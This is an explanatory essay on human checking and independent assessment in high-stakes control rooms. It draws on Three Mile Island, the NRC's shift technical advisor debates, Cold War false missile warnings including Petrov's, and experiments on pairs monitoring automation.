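Closing the valve stopped the leak, and the pressure began to rise. But the crew had corrected only one part of their picture of the situation. If the valve had been open since four o'clock, a great deal of water had left the reactor, and they needed to replace it. According to the Kemeny report, they did not restore the emergency flow for almost another hour. Rogovin's group estimated that the core would have begun to melt if the valve had stayed open for another 30 to 60 minutes. But inspections years later showed that about half of the core had melted.

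### An engineer on every shift

In the summer of 1979, an NRC task force proposed adding a technical advisor to each shift. That September, NRC (1979) described the role's two functions in a letter to plant owners. The first was accident assessment, which meant working out what was happening during an emergency. The second was assessing operating experience, so that a lesson such as the one from Davis-Besse would reach the people who needed it.

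The detailed requirements for the shift technical advisor (STA) followed in 1980. The STA needed a bachelor's degree in engineering or science, or the equivalent, and training in how the plant behaved during accidents and what the control-room instruments could show. The STA advised the shift supervisor, who stayed in command. Plants had to fill the post by January 1980 and have a fully trained person in it a year later.

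The regulators wanted the STA to have some independence from the plant's commercial side, because an operator responsible for keeping the reactor generating electricity has a reason to prefer a reassuring explanation. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of outside experts that advises the NRC, described the original idea as an STA independent of the operations staff. But the NRC did not require a single reporting line, and some plants put their STAs under operations managers while others put them in a separate chain of command.

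The STA therefore brought knowledge and some distance from the crew's picture of the situation, but had no authority to overrule it. An STA who thought a valve was open could only say so and try to persuade the supervisor.

The NRC also treated the post as possibly temporary. In its 1979 letter, it called the STA the preferable short-term method and let plants propose alternatives. The 1980 requirements added that the need for an STA might end once supervisors had better qualifications and control rooms had better displays. The NRC therefore saw the post from the start as a substitute for engineering knowledge that the crew lacked. But if the problem was fixation, teaching the crew more engineering would not necessarily remove the need for someone outside the crew.

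### What the first evaluation found

In 1984 the NRC published NUREG/CR-3396, a contractors' evaluation of the new post of shift technical advisor (STA). The evaluators interviewed 47 people and covered nine plants, which had organised the role in four different ways. They found few significant contributions by STAs in emergencies. Many STAs had little experience of running a plant, and crews were reluctant to use them. At some plants the STA's job in an emergency was to read the procedures aloud.

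That last finding shows how easily the engineer can stop assessing. Someone has to read the procedures, and she seems a good choice because she is in the control room with nothing to operate. But she is then taking part in the process she was supposed to check, and reading out each step and waiting for the reply leaves her no attention for asking whether the crew chose the right procedure.

The evaluation is much weaker evidence on whether STAs could prevent another Three Mile Island. It covered roughly the first two years of the programme, when many STAs were new and few serious events happened. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each plant has a 2 percent chance per year of an emergency in which the crew holds on to a dangerously wrong picture of the situation. Nine plants over two years make 18 plant-years, so the chance of seeing no such emergency is 0.98 to the power of 18, or about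 70 percent. Even a perfect STA would probably have had no such emergency in which to correct the crew.

The interviews may also misstate how much the STA helped. An operator who resented the STA could easily forget a useful question that the STA might remember as decisive. If an STA prompts a crew to recheck a gauge and they then find the fault themselves, the STA's contribution may not appear in anyone's account.

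The findings about inexperience and reluctance still hold, because they did not depend on rare events. The evaluators could see during ordinary months that crews did not want to consult their STA, and that reluctance would be hard to overcome in an emergency.

### One job or two?

By 1984 the NRC was preparing a policy that would let plants give the STA's duties to one of the senior operators already on shift. The arguments are in the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *ACRS Comments on the Final Policy Statement on Engineering Expertise on Shift* (1984) and in the staff's reply ten days later.

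The committee endorsed the option. It wanted better-educated people in the control room in the long run, and thought the merged post would attract them if it brought higher pay and status. It also wanted the change to be gradual, because replacing operators with graduates too quickly would leave less experience on shift.

Three members added their own comments. Harold Lewis complained that the committee had called the merger preferable in 1982 and was now neither repeating nor withdrawing that view. He still supported the merger. David Ward wanted to go further, eventually abolishing the separate post and requiring shift supervisors to hold engineering degrees. He preferred to combine analytical ability with the supervisor's authority rather than expect another engineer to act as a "back-seat driver" in an emergency. For deeper technical help, he thought an on-site engineering group that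 was always on call would be better than one person on each shift.

Jesse Ebersole opposed the merger. He accepted that some shift technical advisors were so inexperienced that they might do more harm than good in a control room, and he suspected that they had made the merger look attractive. But he thought the merged role would lose a third party's different perspective. He argued that an extra person in the cockpit with such a perspective would have prevented the Air Florida crash of January 1982, in which a Boeing 737 took off from Washington in snow and struck the 14th Street Bridge.

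When NRC staff checked the example, the official who had led the crash investigation told them by telephone that a third crew member would not have prevented the accident (NRC, 1984). The staff also cited a presidential task force, which had concluded in July 1981 that safety did not justify adding a third crew member to new airliners. Airlines had flown jets with two-person crews in the United States since the mid-1960s, and accidents had decreased over that period.

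This reply is weaker than it looks. The task force reported six months before the crash, and a falling accident rate across the industry does not show whether a third person would help in the rare cases when two pilots misread their situation. The investigator's view is stronger evidence, but it was one person's judgement about something that had not happened.

Ebersole's example has a different problem, which neither side mentioned: the captain already had a second opinion and didn't act on it. Ice had blocked sensors in the engines, so the main gauges showed more thrust than the engines were producing. The co-pilot noticed during the take-off run that something was wrong and said so several times, but the captain continued. Other engine instruments would have supported the co-pilot. A third person might have persuaded the captain to stop, but the captain might also have dismissed them both.

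The staff agreed with Ebersole that a senior operator who was also the STA would find it harder to keep a diverse perspective. But they thought that combining operating experience with engineering knowledge, and being more readily accepted by the crew, would make up for this.

Neither side claimed that merging the jobs would preserve the shift technical advisor's independence. They disagreed about how much that independence mattered, and the correspondence contains no measurements of it. Ebersole's opponents did not answer his other option, which was to keep the post separate and fill it with experienced people. That would have been expensive, because a plant needs an advisor on every shift.

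### What plants did with the choice

The Commission approved the policy in September 1985. NRC's *Policy Statement on Engineering Expertise on Shift (Generic Letter No. 86-04)* (1986) encouraged plants to move towards the merged role and eventually have the shift supervisor hold it. Under the policy, plants that kept a separate STA should make that person more active on the shift by having them rotate and train with the crew, read the plant logs and attend shift handovers.

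Most plants kept the shift technical advisor (STA) separate from the senior operators. When the NRC staff surveyed plants in May 1991, 32 reactors relied only on senior operators who doubled as STAs, while 79 had a separate STA. At 20 of those 79, the STA was on call and spent much of the shift outside the control room. On-call STAs generally had ten minutes to reach the control room after an emergency began, and some plants provided them with a bed.

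The staff sent their survey paper to the Commission in January 1992, and an NRC official attached it to a letter about a dispute at the Vermont Yankee plant. In that letter, *Collateral Duties of Shift Engineer (Shift Technical Adviser) as Fire Brigade Leader*, Partlow (1992) told the plant's owner that its STA should not lead the fire brigade. The company had argued for a year and a half that leading the brigade made the best use of the STA's knowledge. The staff objected that a fire could cause an event that needed assessing while the one person assigned to assess it was away with the brigade. But they took no action because they were reviewing the whole policy.

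A storm at another plant showed that the worry was realistic. In June 1991, lightning struck the switchyard at Yankee-Rowe in Massachusetts, starting a fire and cutting off outside power and the normal telephones. The reactor shut down. Once the plant was stable, the shift supervisor sent the shift technical advisor to another part of the site to telephone the plant manager. The crew was short of people, and someone had to make the call. A re-assessor is the easiest person to spare because she has no fixed task that visibly fails when she leaves.

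The survey paper attached by Partlow listed problems with each arrangement.

| Arrangement in 1991 | Reactors | What the NRC staff found |
|---|---|---|
| Senior operator doubles as STA | 32 | When this person turns to assessment, few people may remain to direct the crew, read procedures and work the controls; some also had to notify the authorities |
| Separate STA, on shift | 59 | Many trained apart from their crews, and at several plants staff seemed to lack confidence in them |
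| Separate STA, on call | 20 | The practice did not appear to meet the intent of the NRC's policy, and might not work as intended when a crew needed advice |

At 15 plants, separate STAs played no significant part in the ordinary work of the shift. The staff also wrote that someone in the merged post could have difficulty following the emergency procedures as part of the command structure while also giving independent advice on the "big picture". Ebersole had predicted something close to this. His opponents had predicted the separate STAs' lack of credibility, so the survey gave both sides some support.

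The staff reported in 1993 that they were still concerned about on-call STAs and about plants that used STAs as fire brigade leaders or communicators, according to the NRC's later summary, *Issue 175*. The NRC warned the industry but did not change the requirement. It also commissioned a study of staffing at seven plants, which found that none of the owners had used a systematic method to decide how many people they needed. Even people at plants with reactors from the same manufacturer made very different decisions when they talked through the same accident. In 1995 the staff concluded that they did not have enough grounds for new rules covering every plant, and the NRC closed the issue the next year.

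The choice from 1985 therefore still applies to existing US plants. The general staffing rule, which the Commission approved in 1983, sets minimum numbers only for licensed operators. According to the NRC's *Task I.A*, the staff considered whether to require STAs when working on that rule. In practice, plants have to provide the STA function because of the post-accident requirements and their licence terms.

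Staffing plans for new reactors are moving further away from a separate assessor in the control room. The NRC has approved a plan from NuScale, a developer of small reactors, with three licensed operators and no shift technical advisor (STA). The rule that the NRC proposed in 2024 for new kinds of reactor would require a plant to give the crew access to engineering expertise for situations that procedures and training do not cover, but the engineer could be elsewhere. This is because many of these reactors are expected to cool themselves for a long time without human help. If so, it is less urgent to correct a crew's mistaken picture of the plant, and a remote engineer has time to ask for data. She would still depend on the readings the plant sends and on the crew's decision to call.

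### The French safety engineer

Électricité de France (EDF), which runs France's nuclear plants, also created a new post, the safety engineer, after Three Mile Island. The engineer belongs to a department outside operations. During normal operation, the engineer separately assesses the plant's safety each day and compares that assessment with the shift manager's.

In an emergency, the safety engineer comes to the control room and works through a monitoring procedure different from the crew's. This involves checking physical conditions, such as whether the core has enough water and whether the steam generators are removing heat. The engineer repeats these checks at intervals, whatever the crew believes caused the event. If conditions are getting worse, the engineer can call for a change of procedure.

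This addresses a weakness in how many American plants first organised the STA post. An STA whose only instruction is to assess the accident has to work out how while everyone else is busy. The safety engineer has a definite task, which leads her to examine the evidence in a different way from the crew. At Three Mile Island, such a check would have tested directly whether the water was close to boiling. It was, which would have been evidence that the system was not full, even if nobody suspected the relief valve. Many American plants later gave their STAs a similar task, monitoring a set of basic safety functions.

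The arrangement also makes it less important that the engineer is usually on call. She can find out whether the core is covered without having followed the shift, although she would need to know which equipment was out of service before recommending what to do. The daily comparison with the shift manager may also help, because the two get used to disagreeing when nothing is at stake.

The French design is better in theory. But French plants, like American ones, have had very few emergencies that could test it, and the safety engineer still relies on the plant's instruments. If a level gauge is wrong, any two procedures that use it will both be wrong.

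### What simulators show about a fresh viewpoint

The disappointing evaluation of STAs seems to conflict with a well-known result from the same year. David Woods analysed how nuclear crews behaved in simulated emergencies, and the psychologist James Reason summarised the figures in *Human Error* (1990). Twenty-three experienced crews took part in 99 simulations of eight kinds of event. They noticed about half of their errors in carrying out actions but none of their errors in identifying the state of the plant, which were discovered only when someone from outside intervened. Later writers often cite a 1987 handbook chapter by Woods and his colleagues for this finding.

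The difference between the two kinds of error makes sense. An operator who turns the wrong switch usually sees an unexpected result, but one with the wrong picture of the situation chooses actions to suit it. She can often fit the results to that picture too, as the table of readings from Three Mile Island shows.

A finding that crews corrected none of these errors themselves can come from a small sample. If crews had made 15 such errors and corrected none, the true rate of self-correction could still be as high as 18 percent. It is also hard to tell whether an outsider helped by taking a fresh look or by bringing new information. At Halden, the field operator whose call revealed the second leak reported a measurement that the crew had not seen, whereas Mehler looked at temperatures that had been available all night.

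### Crews whose procedures did not fit

In a later study, crews did much better without outside help. Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994), in *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, asked whether operators with detailed emergency procedures still needed to understand an event or needed only to read and carry out each step. The researchers chose events that the procedures did not fully cover and ran them during regular training at two plants, with up to 11 crews from each. They analysed 38 cases.

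In the first kind of event, water from the reactor leaked into a low-pressure system that removes heat after a shutdown. In one version, the crews had to find and isolate the leak without explicit instructions. In the other, a relevant procedure existed, but crews following the written steps could not always reach it. The procedure also did not cover a further leak into a separate cooling system.

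Most crews looked for the source on their own initiative, using plant diagrams and alarm printouts, and tried to isolate the leaks. Meanwhile, they had to keep moving through the procedures to cool the reactor. Some recognised that the steps were leading them in a circle and found another path.

The second kind of event resembled Three Mile Island. The plant lost the feedwater that carries heat away from the reactor, and a relief valve on the pressurizer was leaking. The procedures did not help crews with the leak. Crews could also easily mistake its symptoms for effects of their own efforts to restore cooling, which would also have lowered the pressure. Most crews worked out that cooling could not explain all the symptoms and identified the leak.

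The comparison with 1979 needs some caution. By 1994 every operator in the industry had heard about the relief valve that stuck open at Three Mile Island, so these crews had an alternative explanation ready that the night shift there had lacked. They also knew that they were in a simulator, where trainers usually stage a fault.

Crews that understood the state of the plant did not always act on what they knew. In one version of the event, a caution in the procedure allowed operators to start a safety system by hand if conditions "degraded". This would have made up for the leak, but could have delayed restoring normal heat removal. Most crews did not realise they had this discretion, few showed signs of weighing the two goals, and most let conditions get worse until a more explicit criterion was met.

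In each scenario, at least one crew, or roughly 10 percent, had trouble finding the source of the problem and dealing with it. Roth and colleagues concluded that operators need to be able to assess the situation themselves even with good procedures. They also describe operators who caught their own errors by asking whether the procedure they were following still made sense. These cases qualify the finding from Woods, although catching a wrong turn in a procedure is easier than abandoning a wrong diagnosis.

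### How both findings can be true

The simulator results and the record of the shift technical advisors (STAs) measure different things. Woods studied how crews who had the wrong picture of the situation corrected it. Roth and colleagues studied all crews and found that most formed a good enough picture unaided. The 1984 evaluation examined how often STAs had made a difference. Almost every correction can come from someone with a fresh viewpoint, even if that person is absent, mistaken or ignored most of the time.

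An assessor corrects a wrong picture only if she has her own view of the situation, sees the error and persuades the crew to act. Suppose, using invented numbers, that she has her own view in 50 percent of cases, sees the error in 40 percent of those, and persuades the crew in half of the cases where she sees it. She then corrects 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10 percent, of wrong pictures. If crews correct another 2 percent by themselves, fresh viewpoints account for ten of every twelve corrections, but 88 of every 100 wrong pictures remain uncorrected.

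The same sum shows what the people in the 1984 dispute were arguing about.

| Assessor | Has her own view | Sees the error | Crew acts on it | Wrong pictures corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New engineer in a separate post | 50% | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| Senior operator who doubles as STA | 20% | 80% | 80% | 13% |
| Experienced outsider whom the crew respects | 50% | 80% | 80% | 32% |

On these figures, merging the roles is slightly better than keeping an inexperienced engineer. The figures assume that belonging to the crew cuts the chance of an independent view to 20 percent, but neither side knew the real number. If the chance is 10 percent, the merged role corrects only 6 percent of wrong pictures and Ebersole is right, while at 30 percent it corrects 19 percent and the staff are clearly right.

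The third row assumes that an outsider can gain the crew's respect without losing her independence. The NRC's advice to separate STAs encouraged both, but the two can conflict. An STA who attends the handover, reads the logs and trains with the crew will know the plant better and find it easier to get a hearing. She will also have heard the crew's explanation before forming her own. If she has been in the room since the first alarm, she may have helped to form the crew's picture of the situation, and then she no longer has a fresh viewpoint. An on-call engineer who arrives after ten minutes will have a fresher viewpoint, but will know the plant less well and find it harder to get a hearing.

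Mehler was a licensed supervisor who knew the plant, the night crew had reason to listen to him, and he had been at home while they formed their picture of the situation. Every plant has someone like that coming in at the next shift change. At Three Mile Island, the next shift was due only about three hours after the valve stuck, but that was too late to save much of the core.

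## How were false missile warnings recognised in time?

Officers who watch for a nuclear attack have only minutes to recognise a false warning. During the Cold War, a missile launched from the Soviet Union would have reached the United States in about 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the coast would have arrived sooner. In November 1979 and June 1980, screens in American command posts showed attacks that were not happening. Officers rejected the warnings within minutes each time, though in June nuclear bomber crews had already started their engines.

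### Who judged whether an attack was real

The US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) described how the warning work was divided in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. Satellites and radars sent data to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian command in Colorado. NORAD's computers analysed the data and passed the results to three other command posts. One belonged to the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. The others were the Pentagon's command centre and its backup in Maryland.

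The satellites and the newest coastal radars also sent their data directly to all four posts, so an officer at SAC could compare NORAD's processed account with the data from some of the sensors.

When a sensor detected a launch, NORAD's command director contacted sensor sites and told the other posts whether the launch was a threat, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch*. NORAD also had to state how confident it was that an attack was real. The posts discussed the warning in a series of telephone conferences, each with more senior people than the last. Hart and Goldwater counted the conferences of each kind held between January 1979 and June 1980.

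| Conference | Who took part | Purpose | Number held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Duty officers at the four posts | Decide whether the data show a threat | 3,703 routine, 147 about possible threats |
| Threat assessment | More senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Judge the threat and start protecting forces | 4 |
| Missile attack | All senior officials, including the president | Respond to a threat that persists | 0 |

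The procedure worked as intended in March 1980, when Soviet submarines launched missiles near the Kuril Islands during an exercise. One missile's possible paths included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, so NORAD and the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference. They ended it five minutes later, when they established that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet far east. William Odom, a White House military aide, had joined the call within a minute. In *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, Odom (1980) wrote that the officers might have avoided the conference, but that calling it was prudent.

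NORAD's job was to re-assess the picture of the situation, while SAC had to act on it. Senators Hart and Goldwater asked a number of people whether one command should do both jobs. Nobody they asked was in favour, because the jobs involve different considerations and both would have to be done under extreme pressure. But the senators found little or no formal study of the question.

### Heat and radar

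The system used two physically different kinds of sensor to confirm a warning, a principle called *dual phenomenology*. Satellites detect the heat of a burning rocket motor, while ground radars track solid objects in flight. Some natural events give off heat that resembles a launch but produce no object for a radar to track. A radar can also mistake one object for another, as in October 1979, when a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon registered a falling space object as a submarine-launched missile.

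Radar can confirm or contradict a satellite warning only after a delay. Satellites should detect a missile shortly after launch, coastal radars should detect submarine-launched missiles within minutes, and the northern radars should detect missiles from the Soviet Union several minutes after that. An officer who sees a satellite warning and an empty radar screen must therefore know whether the radar should have detected anything yet.

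Two sensors provide independent evidence only if nothing that handles their reports can corrupt both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each kind of sensor gives a false warning of an attack on one day in 100. If the errors are unrelated, both will give false warnings on the same day about once every 27 years. If a tenth of the false warnings come from a shared computer that corrupts both reports, false warnings will coincide about once every two and a half years. The direct lines to the command posts mattered because they bypassed the shared computer.

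### November 1979: a test on the live display

On 9 November 1979 a simulated Soviet attack appeared on NORAD's live warning display, and the system automatically sent the warning to other command centres. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), test software had moved onto the live display for reasons nobody could explain, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be reproduced. Newspapers had instead reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape.

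*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) relays Defense Secretary Harold Brown's written explanation for President Jimmy Carter. Brown said NORAD's staff could not tell immediately that the attack was false. But within 60 seconds, officials at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed discrepancies between the warning and data directly from the sensors. NORAD began to find them after about a minute. Its display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars were working normally and had detected none. The satellites were also working and showed no launches.

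These observations showed the officers whether the radar was working and whether it had detected any missiles. A broken radar might also have detected nothing, so the officers had to know that it was working before they could count the lack of detections as evidence against an attack.

Brown wrote that the conference conclusively judged the threat false less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes from the appearance of the test data to NORAD's statement that no attack was under way. The two figures may have different start or end points.

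By then the military had launched ten fighters and the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard. Accounts differ about the nuclear forces. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, says that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that nobody had ordered a higher alert for any nuclear forces. He wrote this in a secret report the same month, but he also wanted to reassure the president about the system.

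NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing software, but was refused for lack of funds. After the false alarm, it got a separate $16 million test facility, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors.

### June 1980: twos in place of zeros

The next false warnings came from an error introduced after NORAD's computers had done their analysis. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other posts to check that the lines were open. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. A faulty chip in the equipment that prepared them began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos.

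The fault first appeared on 28 May, when it lasted six seconds, and it lasted much longer on 3 June. The times below come from the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another report from Brown to Carter. They are measured from the first false display at SAC, at about 2:26 a.m. Washington time.

| Minutes | What the screens showed | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | SAC sees 2 missiles, then 200 | SAC telephones NORAD, which has no sign of a launch |
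| Under 2 | | SAC sends crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 6 | SAC sees 2,020 missiles | |
| 12 | The Pentagon sees 200 missiles, and soon afterwards 220 that have supposedly already landed | The duty officer calls a missile display conference, then a threat assessment conference |
| 32 | | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 33 | | SAC ends its alert |

According to Hart and Goldwater, the officers were convinced that the data were false because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. Brown (1980) told Carter in *False Missile Alerts* that the right people had recognised the error within two to three minutes.

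NORAD's own screen never showed the false missiles because its data took another route. This made NORAD a good check on the others, but it also meant that NORAD could not see what their screens showed. When SAC telephoned, the two commands could compare their displays.

Some precautions went ahead even after the warning was recognised as false. The Pentagon's duty officer called the threat assessment conference partly to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat, but such a conference automatically triggered other precautions. An airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had already confirmed that there was no attack. According to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980), Carter's national security adviser, sent to the Pentagon, the president's airborne command post had also taxied into position before the Pentagon told it to hold.

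Zbigniew Brzezinski may have come close to waking the president over one of these alarms. Robert Gates, later defense secretary, wrote in his memoirs that Odom phoned Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then called again to report 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski planned to call Carter, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

Gates blames a misplaced exercise tape, which caused the false warning of November 1979, but *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* (Kimball, 2019) dates the call to Brzezinski to 3 June 1980. June fits the hour of the call better, and the figure of 2,200 missiles seems to have come from the faulty chip. If the June date is right, Brzezinski was preparing for a real attack when officers at the command posts already doubted the warning.

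On 6 June NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false warnings came back. New software meant to catch them did not work at first. SAC's crews started their engines again, although everyone involved had seen the same error three days earlier. This time NORAD immediately said it had no confidence in the displays. According to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), the incident ended without a threat assessment conference. SAC's alert lasted 17 minutes.

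SAC alerted its crews on any warning, however doubtful. Brown explained that bombers no longer waited in the air as they had in the 1950s and 1960s, so they needed a head start to escape an attack on their bases. Starting the engines was easy to reverse and gave the officers time to check the warning.

*3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980), a NORAD talking paper, records that after 6 June SAC would wait for NORAD to state medium or high confidence, or for data directly from the sensors, before acting. NORAD changed the format of its line checks and added a screen that showed what it was sending to the other posts. The command centres also kept a voice line open so that they could quickly tell one another about a false display.

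### What Stanislav Petrov knew

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov faced a similar decision with less evidence. He was in charge of the night shift at a bunker near Moscow that monitored the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. Soon after midnight the system reported a missile launch from the United States, followed by four more, and rated the warning highly reliable. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm.

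Stanislav Petrov explained years later, in interviews with David Hoffman of *The Washington Post* and others, why he had judged the warning false. He expected an American first strike to involve far more than five missiles, and he did not fully trust the new system. Operators looking at the satellite's images could not see any missiles, but poor light made this weak evidence. He also said he had been far from certain.

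Ground radars could not yet confirm or rule out an attack when Petrov made his report, because they could detect missiles only after the missiles had risen above the horizon, many minutes after a satellite would detect the launch. The radars later showed no missiles, which supported his judgement. Investigators concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the heat of rocket motors.

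Yuri Votintsev, the retired general who had commanded Soviet missile defences, made the false alarm public in the 1990s. But Petrov's own account is the main source for his reasons, his doubts and much of what happened in the room. He gave it after he knew the outcome, so hindsight could have made his reasoning seem clearer than it was.

Petrov kept a false warning from going further with his endorsement, but he had no authority to launch missiles, so popular accounts that he prevented a nuclear war may overstate his role. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that neither the Soviet Union nor the United States would have decided to use nuclear weapons on the basis of a single warning system. That statement also defended the Soviet system, and nobody can know whether frightened leaders would have waited for radar to confirm the warning.

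### What made the errors possible to catch

The American officers could check the computer's conclusion against the sensor data. In November 1979 this was essential, because the test scenario imitated a mass attack and its pattern did not immediately reveal that it was a test. In June 1980 the random numbers were themselves suspicious, but the sensor data were still the best evidence that the warning was false. Petrov had no second kind of sensor to consult in time, so he relied much more on his expectation of what an attack would look like.

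The procedure also made a particular person responsible for judging whether the attack was real. NORAD's commander had to say whether the evidence showed an attack, not just whether SAC had followed its checklist. Petrov likewise had to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. On the *Vincennes*, an officer suggested that the aircraft was an airliner, but nobody was assigned to check.

The people who recognised the false warnings all had a few minutes before anyone would take an irreversible step. They also began with good reasons to doubt a sudden, massive attack in peacetime, though those reasons would have been weaker during a crisis.

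### Good judgement or good luck?

Brown thought the November incident had shown that the system worked, because people caught its mistakes. Hart and Goldwater said much the same about June and denied that the United States had come close to starting a nuclear war. But the GAO told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

The political scientist Scott Sagan took a more pessimistic view in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He drew on the theory of *normal accidents*, which holds that failures in complex, tightly connected systems will sometimes combine in unforeseen ways. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he argued that the false alerts could have been more dangerous if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious political tension. Sagan also thought that officials blamed a cheap chip or a misplaced tape for incidents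 that had exposed problems in the design of the command system.

On the last day of the Cuban missile crisis, in October 1962, a radar station in New Jersey reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida. Its operators had been running a test tape when a satellite came over the horizon, and they confused the simulated attack with the real object. NORAD could be sure that the warning was false only when the predicted time of impact passed without an explosion. In 1979, NORAD was still testing software on a live warning system.

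In 1979, the command posts held 78 conferences about possible threats to North America. If these were spread evenly over the year, the chance that one began during any given half-hour false alarm was roughly 0.4 percent. But the events might not be independent, because in a crisis both sides could move forces, run more tests and make unusual demands on their equipment, so several misleading signals would be more likely to arrive together.

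Precautions can add to those signals. In 1980, reporters asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet officers might see American forces going on alert and respond in kind, starting a chain reaction. One official could only say that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

A leader who wants to launch before enemy missiles arrive has less time to wait for data from another sensor. According to the National Security Archive, the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair argued that safeguards weakened in the late 1970s, when US war plans adopted an option to launch missiles while an attack was still under way. Until then, officials had put more weight on confirming an attack before responding.

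The record of successes is too short to settle the argument. If each of the four false warnings on 9 November 1979, 3 June 1980, 6 June 1980 and 26 September 1983 had carried a 20 percent chance of disaster, there would still have been about a 41 percent chance of all four ending safely. The record is also subject to survivorship bias, because if one warning had led to nuclear war, few people would be left to study how well officers handled the others.

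These cases also do not show whether the officers would have recognised a real attack, because someone who called every warning false would have been right all four times. Petrov expected a massive first strike, which could have misled him if the United States had begun with a few missiles aimed at Soviet command posts. Hart and Goldwater asked whether American controllers could have dealt with a real attack that followed a stream of stray data. Brown told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms would not lead people to ignore a real one.

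Checking against a second kind of sensor also gives some protection against this error, because radars should eventually detect real missiles that an officer has dismissed. But under SAC's new rule, crews might start their engines later in a real attack, when a few minutes could decide whether the bombers escaped.

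## Does naming a checker or a dissenter improve judgement?

An organisation can easily copy part of NORAD's arrangement by naming a second person to check a picture of the situation or argue against it. How much protection this gives depends largely on whether the second person makes the same mistakes as the first.

### The arithmetic of a second check

Suppose one person misses 10 percent of false pictures. If a second person also misses 10 percent, and their misses are unrelated, 1 percent get past both. But the second person may tend to miss the same pictures as the first. If the second misses 70 percent of the ones the first missed, 7 percent get past both.

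A checker may miss only 10 percent of all false pictures whether or not she misses the same ones as her colleague. Testing the two people separately would therefore not reveal the overlap, which shows up only when someone counts the errors they both miss. Two people who read the same display, took the same course and discussed the case before deciding have many reasons to make the same mistakes.

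A checker can also reject a picture that is true. Suppose one picture in 1,000 is false, and she catches 90 percent of the false ones but wrongly rejects 2 percent of the true ones. Out of 1,000 pictures, she makes about 20 wrong rejections and 0.9 correct ones. She is right only about once in every 23 objections, so a crew could reasonably learn to ignore her.

A dissenter may still be worth having. If each wrong objection takes ten minutes to check, the crew spends nearly four hours on wrong objections for every correct one. That is worthwhile if the correct one stops them from shooting down an airliner. But if every objection shuts down a power plant, the wrong ones are very expensive. Objections are much more reliable if the crew acts only on those that pass a further test, instead of reversing its decision immediately. Suppose a test on independent evidence supports 90 percent of the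 dissenter's correct objections and 5 percent of her wrong ones. It then supports 0.81 correct objections for every wrong one, so an objection that passes is correct almost half the time.

### Two people watching the same automation

In the cockpit experiments described earlier, people with an automated aid missed events that it did not report. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka tested whether a second person would help. She compared 48 students who flew the simulated aircraft alone with 48 pairs, in which a pilot worked the controls and a co-pilot helped watch the instruments. The co-pilot also had a sheet of multiplication problems to stand in for a real co-pilot's other work.

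On average, the crews missed 1.85 of the six events the aid failed to report and followed 3.25 of its six wrong instructions. Having a second person made no significant difference to either figure.

This result is striking because if one person misses about 31 percent of such events, two independent people should both miss only about 10 percent, or 0.6 of the six. With 48 crews of each kind, Skitka would almost certainly have detected a drop that large. The sums that kept the co-pilots busy may explain part of the result, but real co-pilots are busy too. Mosier's group later studied crews of professional pilots and also found no obvious advantage over individuals.

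Skitka counted errors, so her results don't show whether people in pairs looked at the instruments less often. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey recorded what people looked at in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016). Their 36 participants, nearly all students, ran a simulated control room in a chemical plant. One of their three tasks was to supervise automation that diagnosed the state of reaction chambers. To check a diagnosis fully, a participant had to click on two readings. Half believed they were doing this alone. The others had met a partner, who did the same task behind a screen, and they knew that only the team's result would count.

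| Who was checking | Diagnoses fully checked, out of 144 |
|---|---|
| One person working alone | 112 |
| One person with a partner | 85 |
| Two partners together | 125 |
| Two people who each worked as hard as those alone (calculated) | 137 |

This is *social loafing*, the tendency to put less effort into a task when others share it. The calculated figure in the last row assumes that partners choose independently which diagnoses to check. Over the 48 minutes, people working alone gradually checked more, while people with a partner checked slightly less.

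Cymek and colleagues' results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that loafing can cancel the benefit of a second person. Pairs checked 13 more diagnoses than individuals did, but with so few participants this difference could easily be due to chance. Checking also had no benefit in this experiment, because the automation never made a mistake.

*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) used automation that did fail. People who shared the monitoring and expected only a team result found 25 percent fewer failures than people who worked alone. The combined results of two partners were no better than one person's.

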